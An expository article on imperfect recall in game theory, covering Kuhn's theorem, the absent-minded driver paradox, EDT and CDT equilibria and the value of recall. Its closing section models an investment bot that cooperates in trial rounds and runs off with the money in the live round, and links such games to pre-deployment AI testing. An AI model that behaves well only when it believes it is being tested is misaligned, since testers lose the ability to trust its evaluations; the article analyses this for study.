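# When forgetting helps: imperfect recall in adversarial team games and other multi-agent decisions

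## Information sets, memory and forgetting in games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. A player in a game has *imperfect recall* when it forgets something it once knew or did, and *perfect recall* when it never does. Forgetting can help a player by changing how the others act. A player that remembers a fact but ignores it could still use it later, and the other players take that into account. Forgetting the fact removes that option, and the player gains if the others then treat it more favorably.

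Nearly the entire literature, including applied work, assumes perfect recall, as Foo and Schipper (2025) observe in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*. This is a strong assumption for people. Halpern and Pass (2022) point out in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* that most bridge players cannot remember the complete bidding in the middle of a game, although it can matter a great deal. Perfect recall is optional for software, since designers can build an AI agent to forget particular pieces of information, as Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) note in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*.

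### A small game tree

Game theorists draw a game that unfolds over time as a tree. Each branching point, or node, belongs either to a player or to chance. A player picks one of the branches, which represent the available actions, while chance picks a branch with fixed probabilities. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, where every player receives a payoff, a number that measures how good that ending is for that player.

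Halpern and Pass work with a small tree that has only one player. Chance moves left or right with equal probability. The player sees the move and either stops or continues. If it continues, it forgets what it saw and has to guess which way chance moved. The payoffs are:

| Chance moves | Player stops | Continues, guesses left | Continues, guesses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 3 | −6 |
| Right | 2 | −2 | 4 |

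The player can act at four nodes: one where it has just seen "left", one where it has just seen "right", and two where it has to guess. It cannot tell the two guessing nodes apart, so they form a single *information set*, a group of nodes that a player cannot distinguish when it acts. Each of the other two nodes is its own information set. A plan can prescribe only one action per information set, so the player cannot plan to guess left at one guessing node and right at the other.

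The best plan is to stop after "left", and to continue after "right" and then guess right. It earns 2 or 4 with equal probability, 3 on average. A player following this plan knows the answer when it has to guess, because it would have stopped if chance had moved left. The player has forgotten an event but still remembers its plan, and Halpern and Pass stress how important remembering the plan is. They make the two sides of the tree symmetric by changing the payoffs to 3 for any correct guess and −6 for any wrong one. There are now two equally good plans, one that continues only after "left" and one that continues only after "right". A player that has forgotten which plan it adopted cannot tell what to guess, and might prudently stop in both cases.

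### Perfect recall, and three ways to lose it

The mathematician Harold Kuhn introduced perfect recall in 1953, and the usual definition today compares a player's own past at different nodes. For a player *i* and a node *h*, let seq*ᵢ*(*h*) be the ordered list of *i*'s information sets on the path from the root to *h*, excluding *h* itself, together with the action *i* took at each. Player *i* has perfect recall if seq*ᵢ*(*h*) = seq*ᵢ*(*h*′) for every two nodes *h* and *h*′ in the same information set of *i*. A player with a full memory could use any difference in its own past to tell two nodes apart, so nodes it cannot tell apart must share the same past. The guessing game violates this condition because its two guessing nodes have different lists, "saw left, continued" and "saw right, continued". Textbooks and papers word the condition in several ways, but Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove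 in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall* that the known definitions are equivalent, even for games that never end.

Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games* splits the definition of perfect recall into three requirements: a player must remember what it knew, it must remember what it did, and its information sets must have a clear order in time. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a one-player example of how each requirement can fail.

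*Forgetting what one knew* is the failure in the guessing game, where the player had the information about chance's move and lost it.

A player can *forget what it did* even in a game without chance moves. This happens when it reaches an information set whose nodes follow different earlier actions of its own.

A player shows *absentmindedness* when a single path through the game passes through one of the player's information sets more than once, so the player cannot tell whether they have already been there in this play of the game. In Piccione and Rubinstein's example, a driver cannot tell the first motorway exit from the second.

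*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) defines one information set as later than another if some node in the first follows some node in the second. "Past" and "future" make sense only if no information set is later than itself. Absentmindedness violates this condition, since the driver's information set is later than itself. Order in time can also break down without absentmindedness. Schlegel and Sun mention people who send transactions to a blockchain, a shared ledger whose operators decide the sequence. The senders do not know which of their own moves will count as earlier.

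In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider only games in which all nodes of an information set lie at the same depth in the tree. This restriction rules out absentmindedness because a player effectively knows how many moves have been made, and so cannot confuse a second visit with a first, even if it has forgotten everything else.

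### Strategies and Kuhn's theorem

A *pure strategy* is a plan that fixes one action at every information set. A player using a *mixed strategy* picks a pure strategy at random before play and follows it to the end. A player using a *behavioural strategy* instead randomises independently each time it acts, with fixed probabilities at each information set.

Kuhn proved in 1953 that mixed and behavioural strategies are equivalent under perfect recall. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and the reverse also holds. At each information set, the behavioural strategy plays each action as often as the mixed strategy prescribes it, counting only the plans that are compatible with the player's own earlier moves. This works because, under perfect recall, those earlier moves are the same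 at every node of the information set.

A player with 20 information sets and two actions at each has more than a million pure strategies, so a mixed strategy may need over a million probabilities, while a behavioural strategy needs 20. Kuhn also proved a converse, that a game has perfect recall if every mixed strategy has a behavioural equivalent. Foo and Schipper remark that most textbooks leave this out.

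A two-move example shows how the theorem fails when a player forgets. The player calls heads or tails, forgets its call, then calls again. It wants the two calls to match and to be heads half the time. A mixed strategy achieves both if the player tosses a fair coin before play to choose between "heads both times" and "tails both times". If the player instead randomizes independently at each call, with probability *p* of heads at the first and *q* at the second, the calls match with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). This is only 1/2 when *p* = *q* = 1/2, and it reaches 1 only if the player always calls heads or always calls tails. Kuhn's construction would require the second call to be heads with probability 1 after heads and 0 after tails, but both cases fall in the same information set, so the player must use the same probability for both.

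Playing alone, the player would lose nothing by this, since "always heads" matches every time. It can lose when an opponent profits from predicting its calls. Suppose an opponent names heads or tails without hearing the calls, and must pay the player 1 if the calls match each other but differ from the face the opponent named. This is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss. A natural measure of how well a side can do in such a game is its *maxmin value*, the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. With the coin toss before play, the player guarantees 1/2. With independent draws, it gets (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the opponent names heads and *pq* if the opponent names tails, and the smaller of these is never more than 1/4.

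The calling game also has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. John Nash showed that every finite game has one in mixed strategies. The calling game has none in behavioural strategies because, however the opponent randomises, the player's best reply is to call the same face every time, and the opponent would then name that face. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) treat this kind of failure as a sign of a deeper conceptual problem with imperfect recall, not just a technical nuisance.

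*Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) takes behavioural strategies as the standard way for a forgetful player to randomise, arguing that a mixed strategy coordinates actions across information sets and so implicitly assumes memory. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) makes the same argument and traces it to Kuhn. The thesis *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* supports them on one point, that mixed strategies can contain a type of information that is missing from both the information sets and behavioural strategies.

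The objection seems right for a single agent with no notes. The agent would also have to remember the result of the coin toss, and a player that forgets its own call but remembers the toss has an oddly selective memory. The objection is much weaker if several people carry out the plan, because they can toss the coin together before they part and each leave with instructions. The choice between mixed and behavioural strategies is therefore an assumption about what information the players retain.

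In a game without absentmindedness, every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, so mixed strategies can do everything that behavioural ones can and sometimes more. An absentminded player, however, can use independent draws to get results that no mixed strategy can. Suppose it faces the same choice between "go on" and "stop" twice without knowing which time it is. Its two pure strategies are to stop at once and never to stop. It can go on once and then stop only if it randomises afresh on each visit, and at even odds this happens a quarter of the time. Halpern and Pass conclude that neither kind of strategy is enough in general. They let a player draw a behavioural strategy at random before play, an idea that goes back to the mathematician John Isbell in 1957.

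### Forgetting, not knowing, ignoring and not being told

A poker player never sees the opponent's cards. Nodes that differ only in those cards lie in the same information set, yet the player's own past is identical at all of them, so it has perfect recall. What it lacks is *perfect information*, which a player has only if each of its information sets contains a single node. To measure the effect of memory separately, Berker and colleagues define the *perfect-recall refinement* of a game: the same tree and payoffs, with a player's information sets split just enough for it to remember everything it once knew and did. In one of their one-player examples, the best achievable payoff is 2/3 for the forgetful player, 3/2 in the refinement, and 2 if the player can also see a chance move that it never observed in the original game. Only the rise from 2/3 to 3/2 is due to memory. (Foo and Schipper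 study a further condition, unawareness, in which a player has never even conceived of some of the possible moves. A player like that may invent a past to explain how it got where it is, and they need an extra condition against such delusions before Kuhn's theorem holds.)

A player with perfect recall can choose to ignore what it remembers. In the perfect-recall refinement, it can take the same action at all the information sets that the refinement has split, and so can carry out any plan it had as a forgetful player. Memory therefore cannot lower the best result of a player who acts alone. But a player who remembers can also change its mind halfway, and any other players will take this into account. They have no reason to do so if they know the player has forgotten.

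A player can have imperfect recall without a failing memory. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver at the 17th exit of a motorway who has a perfect mental picture of every intersection but still cannot work out that this is the 17th. They also describe Isbell's interpretation, in which the player is an organisation whose agents have the same interests and act on different occasions. One employee may learn something on Monday that another does not know when acting on Tuesday, because the two cannot talk or because their instructions have to stay simple. Nobody has forgotten anything, but the organisation has the information sets of a forgetful player, and game theorists can treat a whole team as one such player.

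An information set does not show why the player cannot tell its nodes apart. Battigalli and Generoso (2021), in *Information Flows and Memory in Games*, object to this on principle. They note that in a friendly game of chess, both players see every move but have to memorise the earlier ones, while an online platform keeps a log that both can consult. The standard tree does not separate this difference in the rules from a difference in the players' minds. Battigalli and Generoso propose describing the messages that players receive separately from the players' ability to retain them. They prove that any pattern of information sets, including one with absentmindedness, can result from some combination of the two. Different combinations can also generate the same pattern. Piccione and Rubinstein avoid part of the problem by assuming that their player is not allowed to use any external device,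 such as a notebook, to keep track of what it would otherwise lose.

Whether a player has forgotten something or never knew it depends partly on how the game tree is drawn. Berker and colleagues show this by adding dummy nodes to any game in which a player lacks some information. Just before each of the player's decisions, they insert a node that belongs to the same player, has only one available action, and forms its own information set. The player "knows" exactly where it is at the dummy node, but can't use that knowledge and loses it at the real decision that follows. Its real choices and payoffs are the same as before. By the formal definition, however, the missing information now counts as forgotten, and the perfect-recall refinement of the new game gives the player perfect information. Any estimate of what memory is worth therefore depends on judging whether the player ever really had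 the information in the situation being modelled.

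## Why forgetting does not help a player who acts alone

A player who acts alone faces only chance, and chance moves with the same probabilities whatever the player knows, so extra memory cannot lower the best payoff the player can achieve. In the guessing game above, the forgetful player's best plan earns 3 on average. A player with full memory can still follow that plan, but can also continue whichever way chance moved and guess correctly each time, which earns 3 or 4 with equal probability, or 3.5 on average.

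Berker and colleagues prove this for every one-player game by copying strategies from the forgetful version of the game into the version with memory. The argument has four premises:

1. Restoring memory changes only the player's information sets. The tree, the payoffs and the chance probabilities stay the same.
2. It splits information sets and never merges them, so each new information set lies inside a single old one.
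3. The player can copy any old strategy by using, at each new information set, the probabilities it used at the old one. Every path through the tree is then as likely as before, so the expected payoff is the same.
4. The player uses the best strategy it has.

The best payoff with memory is therefore at least as high as the best payoff without it.

This argument assumes that remembering uses no resources and that nobody reacts to it. A player with limited storage or computation may prefer to forget, and in some games with several players, everyone ends up worse off when one of them remembers more. The argument also covers only added memory, and a player who gains one piece of information but loses another can do worse than before. Finally, it compares best strategies, so it assumes that the player can find its best strategy and stick to it. Most of the difficulties for a lone player come from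 this last assumption.

### The perfect-recall refinement and the value of recall

The perfect-recall refinement keeps two nodes *h* and *h*′ in the same information set of player *i* together if seq*ᵢ*(*h*) = seq*ᵢ*(*h*′), meaning that the player has passed through the same information sets and taken the same actions on the way to each. Otherwise, it puts them in separate information sets. These splits also change the information sets that appear in these sequences, but Berker and colleagues prove that one round of splitting is enough. They also prove that the result is the coarsest possible, meaning that any other splitting that produces perfect recall includes all of these splits and may add more.

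The *value of recall* is a ratio:

value of recall = (payoff in the perfect-recall refinement) ÷ (payoff in the original game)

Both payoffs must come from the same solution concept, a rule for predicting how the player will play. The natural rule for a lone player is that it uses its best strategy, and the ratio is then never below 1. Other rules can allow several outcomes with different payoffs, so the definition must also specify whether to use the best or the worst. Berker and colleagues assume no payoff is negative, because the ratio would otherwise be hard to interpret.

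### The absent-minded driver

The best-known example of a forgetful lone player is Piccione and Rubinstein's driver, who sits in a bar planning his trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0) and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he reaches a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). At an exit, he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

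His two pure strategies are to exit, which pays 0, and to continue, which pays 1. He can do better by randomising. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

If the driver tosses a fair coin at each exit, the expected payoff is 1.25. The expected payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 when the driver continues with probability *p* = 2/3, where the slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero. A driver with a memory continues once, then exits, and gets 4. The value of recall is the ratio of these two payoffs, 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

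The value of recall depends on where the payoff scale starts. Adding 10 to every payoff would lower it from 3 to about 1.24 without changing any of the driver's decisions. The ratio is therefore more useful for comparing games on a common scale than for measuring how much memory helps in absolute terms.

Absentmindedness is the only reason for a lone player to randomise. Isbell showed in 1957 that without absentmindedness, some pure strategy does at least as well as any behavioural strategy. Conversely, for any tree with absentmindedness, there are payoffs for which randomising at each visit beats every pure strategy.

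### The plan and the junction

Suppose the driver follows the best plan, *p* = 2/3, and arrives at an exit. He reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so three out of every five exits he reaches are first exits. It seems reasonable for him to believe with probability 0.6 that he is at the first exit.

Piccione and Rubinstein then let him choose *p* again. At the first exit, a new *p* would pay 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. At the second it would pay *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff is

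0.6(4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4(4 − 3*p*),

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. By this calculation, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. (The figure of 1.6 is higher than 4/3 because it is an average over exits reached, and the trips on which he passes the first exit safely count twice.) Yet a driver who always reasons like this and continues with probability 1/3 averages only 1 per trip, the same as if he never exited at all.

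Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox. People often abandon a plan because they learn something or because their tastes change, but the driver knew all along that he would reach an exit, and he still wants to get home. They show that he would keep to his plan only if he were certain of being at the first exit, a belief they find unreasonable. If they are right, the driver loses more from forgetting than the value of recall suggests, because he cannot be sure of getting even the expected payoff of 4/3.

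Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations at the two stages do differ, but that there is no inconsistency. Their position, as Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, summarise it, is that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is now. He has to take his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue there with probability 2/3:

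- If he continues now, he is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and can expect 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 from the rest of the trip. With probability 0.4 he is at the second exit and gets 1. The average is 1.6.
- If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. The average is also 1.6.

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion note, states more generally that the driver's optimal decision when he plans is also optimal when he acts.

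The reply seems right about the arithmetic. In the calculation that produced 1/3, the driver's new choice at the first exit also changes what he does at the second. But he still gives the second exit a weight of 0.4, based on the old plan, and adds the effect of the new choice there again, so he counts that effect twice. Piccione and Rubinstein had themselves shown in their original paper that the best plan is consistent if one treats the driver at each exit as a separate decision maker. Researchers still disagree about whether a driver who changes his mind at one exit should expect to do the same at the other.

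Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set contains two nodes on the same path, and that the paradox then disappears. For example, one could replace the driver with two agents who handle one exit each, and toss a coin to decide who goes first without telling either of them the result. But this new problem has the same solution as the original only if both agents must use the same strategy. Otherwise, one agent can always exit while the other always continues, so that they get home half the time and average 2, which beats the driver's 4/3.

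### EDT and CDT equilibrium

Two theories of rational choice differ on whether the driver should expect to act the same way at both exits. Under *evidential decision theory* (EDT), a person treats a choice as evidence about everything it is correlated with, including their own choices at other times. Under *causal decision theory* (CDT), a person counts only what the choice causes. Game theorists use both theories to define equilibria for a single forgetful player. Both definitions start from the *multiselves approach*, described in *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In this approach, a player at one information set cannot influence what it does at the others, so it looks for the best action at that set and takes the rest of its strategy as given.

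- A strategy is an *EDT equilibrium* if the player cannot gain at any information set by switching to different probabilities there *on every visit*.
- It is a *CDT equilibrium* if the player cannot gain at any information set by switching *on one visit only*, while keeping to the strategy on all other visits.

The two notions differ only under absentmindedness, since otherwise no path visits an information set twice.

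Each theory also needs a matching rule for what to believe on arrival. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs CDT with *generalised thirding*, where the probability of being at a node is that node's share of all expected visits to the information set. The driver used this rule to get 0.6. The paper pairs EDT with *generalised double halving*, which weights each complete path through the tree by its probability, however many times it visits the information set. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and remembers no earlier waking. On waking, "thirders" give heads a probability of 1/3 and "halvers" give it 1/2.) An EDT driver who uses generalised double halving maximises the original function 4*p* − 3*p*², so he too chooses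 2/3. The paradox arises only when the driver combines the belief from one pair with the decision theory from the other.

CDT equilibrium has a simple mathematical meaning. Suppose the driver plans to continue with probability *q*. For a single visit, multiply the chance of reaching each exit by the gain from continuing there, and add the results:

1 × (4 − 3*q*) + *q* × (1 − 4) = 4 − 6*q*.

This is the slope of his payoff function. In every one-player game, adding up the payoff from taking an action on a single visit in this way gives the partial derivative of the expected payoff with respect to the probability of that action. Tewolde and colleagues use this to prove that the CDT equilibria are exactly the points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. In the driver's game, the only such point is 2/3.

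Every best strategy is an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium. Two games show that neither statement holds in reverse.

In a *matching game*, the player chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and chooses again. It gets 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts, and 0 for a mismatch. Choosing left both times is an EDT equilibrium, even though choosing right both times is better, because changing either choice alone leads to a mismatch. Tewolde and colleagues point out in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the 2 could be any larger number, so an equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best strategy.

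In the second game, the road is longer, and the driver gets 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, and 0 otherwise. "Always exit" is a CDT equilibrium because if he continued once, he would take the next exit and still get 0. It is not an EDT equilibrium, because he would average 8/9 by continuing with probability 2/3 at every exit.

These weaker notions matter to a lone player because its best strategy is often too hard to compute in practice. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 one-player problems. They aimed for CDT equilibria because a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum failed on all but tiny instances. An agent that learns or optimises step by step may therefore settle on an equilibrium that is not its best strategy.

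### How much forgetting can cost

Forgetting can lower a lone player's best payoff only if the game has absentmindedness or chance moves. In a game with neither, the path to the leaf with the highest payoff passes through each information set at most once, so a pure strategy can prescribe the right action at each. No chance move can divert the player from that path, so it is certain to reach the leaf even if it forgets. This is why the lone player in the heads-or-tails calling game lost nothing by forgetting its first call.

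*Absentmindedness* hurts when the path to a good leaf requires different actions on different visits to the same information set. Suppose a path visits an information set *n* times and uses a certain action there *k* times. A player who wants to follow this path can choose the action with probability *k*/*n* on each visit. Berker and colleagues define the *absentmindedness coefficient* α(*z*) of a leaf *z* by multiplying together the terms (*k*/*n*)*ᵏ* for all actions that the path uses at information sets it visits more than once. In a game without chance moves, a forgetful player can reach *z* with probability α(*z*), and so can secure at least α(*z*) times the payoff there. A player with memory gets the highest payoff in the game. Writing *u*(*z*) for the payoff at *z* and *z*\* for the best leaf, this gives

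value of recall ≤ max *u*(*z*) ÷ max α(*z*)*u*(*z*) ≤ 1/α(*z*\*).

On the path home, the driver takes each action once in two visits, so the path's coefficient is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the bound is 4. The actual value of recall is 3 because he sometimes ends up at the motel, which has a positive payoff. If the motel were worth nothing, his best plan would be to toss a fair coin at each exit, for an expected payoff of 1, and the value of recall would be exactly 4.

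The loss can grow very quickly with the number of visits. In an example from Berker and colleagues, a player must choose left in the first half of *n* rounds and right in the second half, and gets 1 if it makes no mistake and 0 otherwise. Its memory resets each round. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin every round, which succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ. With ten rounds this is less than one in a thousand, while a player who could count the rounds would always succeed. The value of recall is therefore 2ⁿ, which equals the upper bound.

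*Chance moves* hurt a player who sees the result of one and forgets it before it matters. Without absentmindedness, a player with a full memory has a pure best strategy, so only chance determines which leaf it reaches. To count the possible leaves, Berker and colleagues define a *branching factor* β(*h*) for each chance node *h* by adding up the branches at *h*. A branch counts as one if no chance moves follow it, and otherwise as the largest branching factor below it. After *h*, a pure strategy can lead to at most β(*h*) different leaves.

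The player's expected payoff is a sum with one term for each of these leaves. Each term is the payoff at the leaf times the *chance coefficient* χ(*z*), the product of the chance probabilities along the path to it. If there are *m* leaves, at least one term is at least 1/*m* of the total. A forgetful player can play the actions that lead to that leaf and so keep at least 1/*m* of the payoff, and the value of recall is at most the largest branching factor in the game.

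This bound is also tight. Suppose chance picks one of *n* actions with equal probability. The player sees the pick and must play that action twice to earn 1, but forgets the pick and its first move before making the second. It gets the first move right and has to guess the second. It therefore earns 1/*n* on average, compared with 1 if it remembered, so the value of recall is *n*. This factor can also grow exponentially, since *k* coin tosses in a row have a branching factor of 2*ᵏ*. But a game can have many chance moves without any forgetting, so its true value of recall may still be 1.

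When a game has both features, the bounds multiply: the value of recall is at most the largest β(*h*) divided by the smallest α(*z*).

The results above compare best strategies. A player in a poor EDT equilibrium can lose more, and the matching game shows that this loss has no general limit. Berker and colleagues find a limit for games they call *smooth*, a condition they adapt from research on selfish behaviour in games with many players. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if it has a reference strategy that meets the following condition for every starting strategy. If the player switches from the starting strategy to the reference strategy at one information set, the resulting payoff, averaged over all choices of that information set, must be at least λ times the best achievable payoff minus μ times the payoff of the starting strategy. In an EDT equilibrium no single switch helps, so the player's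 payoff is at least as high as this average, and therefore at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best payoff. In one class of examples, the player picks an item at each information set, and each item adds less the more the player already has. Every EDT equilibrium in these games earns at least half of the best payoff.

### When more memory makes a lone player worse off

More memory can lower the payoff even of a player who acts alone, if we judge by the worst equilibrium instead of the best strategy. In an example from Berker and colleagues, the player chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. The example works if the player gets 1 for left and then left, 0.01 for right and then left, and 0 whenever its second choice is right.

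Without memory, the player has only one equilibrium, which is to choose left twice and get 1. Left is the better second choice whatever the first choice was, and given that, left is also the better first choice.

With memory, the player can make its second choice depend on its first, and a second equilibrium appears. The player goes right and then left, which pays 0.01, but it would go right second if it had started with left. Changing only the first choice would therefore lead to left and then right, which pays 0. Changing only the choice after left has no effect, because the player never starts with left. No single change helps, so the strategy is both an EDT and a CDT equilibrium. Under the worst equilibrium, the value of recall is 0.01, and a smaller payoff in place of 0.01 would bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

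The copying argument still holds here, since the player can still go left twice. But memory has also created a situation that the player avoids because it would choose badly there, and because the player never reaches it, the bad choice never causes a loss. The forgetful player could not have this problem, because it had to make the same second choice in both situations and always reached one of them. A person who reviewed the whole plan at once would notice the problem and change both choices together. This is a danger only for players who revise one choice at a time, such as an organisation whose departments each adjust their own rules, or a learning algorithm that improves its strategy in small steps.

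Stricter equilibrium notions rule out the bad equilibrium. Lambert and colleagues introduced one for CDT. Berker and colleagues call it *CDT-Nash* and add an analogous one for EDT, *EDT-Nash*. Both require the player's behaviour to be equivalent to the limit of a sequence of strategies that take every action with positive probability, so that the player sometimes reaches every situation. As the strategies approach this limit, the possible gain from a change at each information set, divided by the probability of getting there (or, for CDT, by the expected number of visits), must shrink to zero. In the example, the player now sometimes starts with left by accident. It would then gain 1 by going left again, however rare the accident, so the bad equilibrium does not meet this condition. With perfect recall, a lone player's only equilibria of either kind are its best strategies, so under these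 notions full memory cannot hurt the player, even in the worst equilibrium.

Dividing by the probability of getting there is essential, but not everyone would accept it. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde and colleagues argue that an AI agent or a team should judge a change by its effect on the expected payoff from the start of the game. An accident that happens once in a million games then contributes almost nothing, so the bad equilibrium remains an equilibrium. Under their approach, the agent needs no beliefs about situations it never reaches, but a lone agent can have a very bad equilibrium that it could escape by changing two choices at once.

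Even the stricter notions do not protect a player who regains only part of its memory. Berker and colleagues show this with an EDT-Nash equilibrium, and the matching game illustrates how it can happen. Two rights still pay 2, two lefts pay 1, and a mismatch pays 0, but now the player's memory comes in three strengths:

| What the player knows at the second move | Best payoff | Payoff in the worst EDT-Nash equilibrium |
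|---|---|---|
| Neither which move this is nor its first choice | 2 | 2 |
| Which move this is, but not its first choice | 2 | 2/3 |
| Which move this is and its first choice | 2 | 2 |

A player who knows nothing has a single information set, so switching from left to right changes both moves and raises its payoff from 1 to 2. It therefore cannot get stuck on left. A player who knows only which move it is making can change one move without the other, so it can get stuck on left twice, which pays 1. Occasional accidents do not help, because it already reaches both information sets in every game, and going left at one move is the best response to going left at the other. It does even worse if it goes right with probability 1/3 at each move. Left and right then pay the same at either move, so changing one move does not help, and it averages only 2/3. A player with full memory who has gone right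 once, even by accident, knows that going right again pays 2. It can count on this when it makes its first choice.

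## How forgetting can make a player worth trusting

When someone must decide whether to deal with a player, giving the player more memory can leave both worse off, because the other side will not trust the player to ignore a memory that would be profitable to use.

### Alice and Bobble

Berker and colleagues show this with a story in which Alice has a small amount of money, ε (between 0 and 1), and an investment bot, Bobble. If Alice walks away, she keeps ε. If she trusts Bobble, it first goes through a free trial without access to her money. If Bobble defects in the trial, the game ends and Alice receives another ε as compensation. If it cooperates, Bobble gets her money and can either invest it for her or run away with it.

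| What happens | Bobble gets | Alice gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice walks away | 0 | ε |
| Bobble defects in the trial | 0 | 2ε |
| Bobble cooperates in the trial, then runs away | 3 | 0 |
| Bobble cooperates both times | 2 | 1 |

Suppose Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over. It is then absentminded, like the driver on the motorway, and has to cooperate with the same probability *p* both times. If Alice trusts it, its expected payoff is

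2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − *p*²,

which keeps rising until *p* = 1. Bobble does best by always cooperating, because any chance of running away with the money comes with an equal chance of defecting in the trial, which pays nothing. Alice trusts it, so Bobble gets 2 and she gets 1.

With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then run away, for a payoff of 3. Alice foresees this and walks away, so Bobble gets 0 and Alice gets ε, which can be arbitrarily small. Bobble's value of recall is therefore zero.

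In the one-player examples, full memory hurt the player only if they ended up in a bad equilibrium. Here the harm can't be avoided by reaching a better equilibrium, because Berker and colleagues prove that each version of the game has only one equilibrium outcome, whether one uses Nash, EDT or CDT equilibrium. This result depends on the compensation, which makes trusting a forgetful Bobble worthwhile for Alice at every *p*, since *p*² + 2ε(1 − *p*) is always greater than ε. Without it, there would be a second equilibrium in which Alice expects Bobble to defect and walks away, so Bobble never gets a chance to prove her wrong.

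### How many trials it takes

One trial is enough here because the temptation is mild: running away pays only one and a half times as much as cooperating. As an illustration of the general case, suppose there are *n* trial rounds followed by one live round, and Bobble cannot tell any of them apart. It gets 0 if it defects in a trial, 1 if it cooperates throughout, and *T* if it defects in the live round, where *T* is greater than 1. If it cooperates with probability *p* in every round, its expected payoff is

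*p*ⁿ⁺¹ + *T* *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*).

The slope of this function is *p*ⁿ⁻¹ × [*nT* − (*n* + 1)(*T* − 1)*p*]. The payoff therefore rises until *p* reaches *nT* ÷ [(*n* + 1)(*T* − 1)] and falls after that. Full cooperation is best if this turning point is at 1 or beyond, which is the case exactly when

*T* ≤ *n* + 1.

Counting rounds gives the same result more quickly. A Bobble that always cooperates passes through *n* + 1 rounds that look the same, so the chance that the present round is the live one is 1/(*n* + 1). Defecting now yields *T*/(*n* + 1) on average, while cooperating yields 1. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) derive the same optimum in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* for a game with the same payoffs.

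Above the threshold, Bobble cooperates only some of the time, with probability

*p* = *n*/(*n* + 1) × *T*/(*T* − 1).

For a temptation of *T* = 10, this gives:

| Trials | Chance of cooperating in each round | Defects in a trial | Runs away with the money | Cooperates to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 44% | 25% | 31% |
| 3 | 0.83 | 42% | 10% | 48% |
| 6 | 0.95 | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| 9 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

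However large the temptation, *p* never falls below *n*/(*n* + 1), because Bobble has to get through every trial before it can steal anything.

Alice may still want to trust a bot like this. Suppose she keeps a stake *s*, with no compensation this time, if she walks away or if Bobble fails a trial. She gets 1 if Bobble cooperates to the end and 0 if it runs away. Her stake is at risk only in the live round, where Bobble cooperates with probability *p*, so trusting it is better than walking away whenever *p* is greater than *s*. With one trial and *T* = 10, she should trust it with any stake below 0.56, even though it cooperates to the end less than a third of the time. Bobble does better with few trials, averaging about 2.8 with one but only 1 with nine.

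This assumes that Bobble finds its best strategy. With two or more trials, "always defect" is also a CDT equilibrium, because a bot that cooperated in one trial would still defect in the next. A bot that adjusts its behaviour one visit at a time could get stuck in that equilibrium, and Alice would then be right to walk away.

Researchers use games of this kind to model how AI systems are tested before deployment. In Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark problems, for example, the system being tested cannot tell a simulation from reality.

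### Four conditions for the gain

Bobble gains from forgetting because four things are true at once:

1. Alice knows that it forgets.
2. She responds to this.
3. Bobble has no other way to commit itself.
4. The forgetting is credible.

*If Alice does not know* that Bobble forgets, she expects it to run away and does not trust it. Bobble then gets 0, even though it would have cooperated. Suppose instead she thinks that Bobble forgets with probability *r*. A forgetful Bobble would give her 1 and one that remembers would give her 0, so trusting it gives her *r* on average, and she should do so if *r* is greater than ε. When the stake is small, even a small chance that Bobble forgets is enough. To study forgetting, Schlegel and Sun imagine a pill that erases chosen memories, and they assume that the other players see who takes it.

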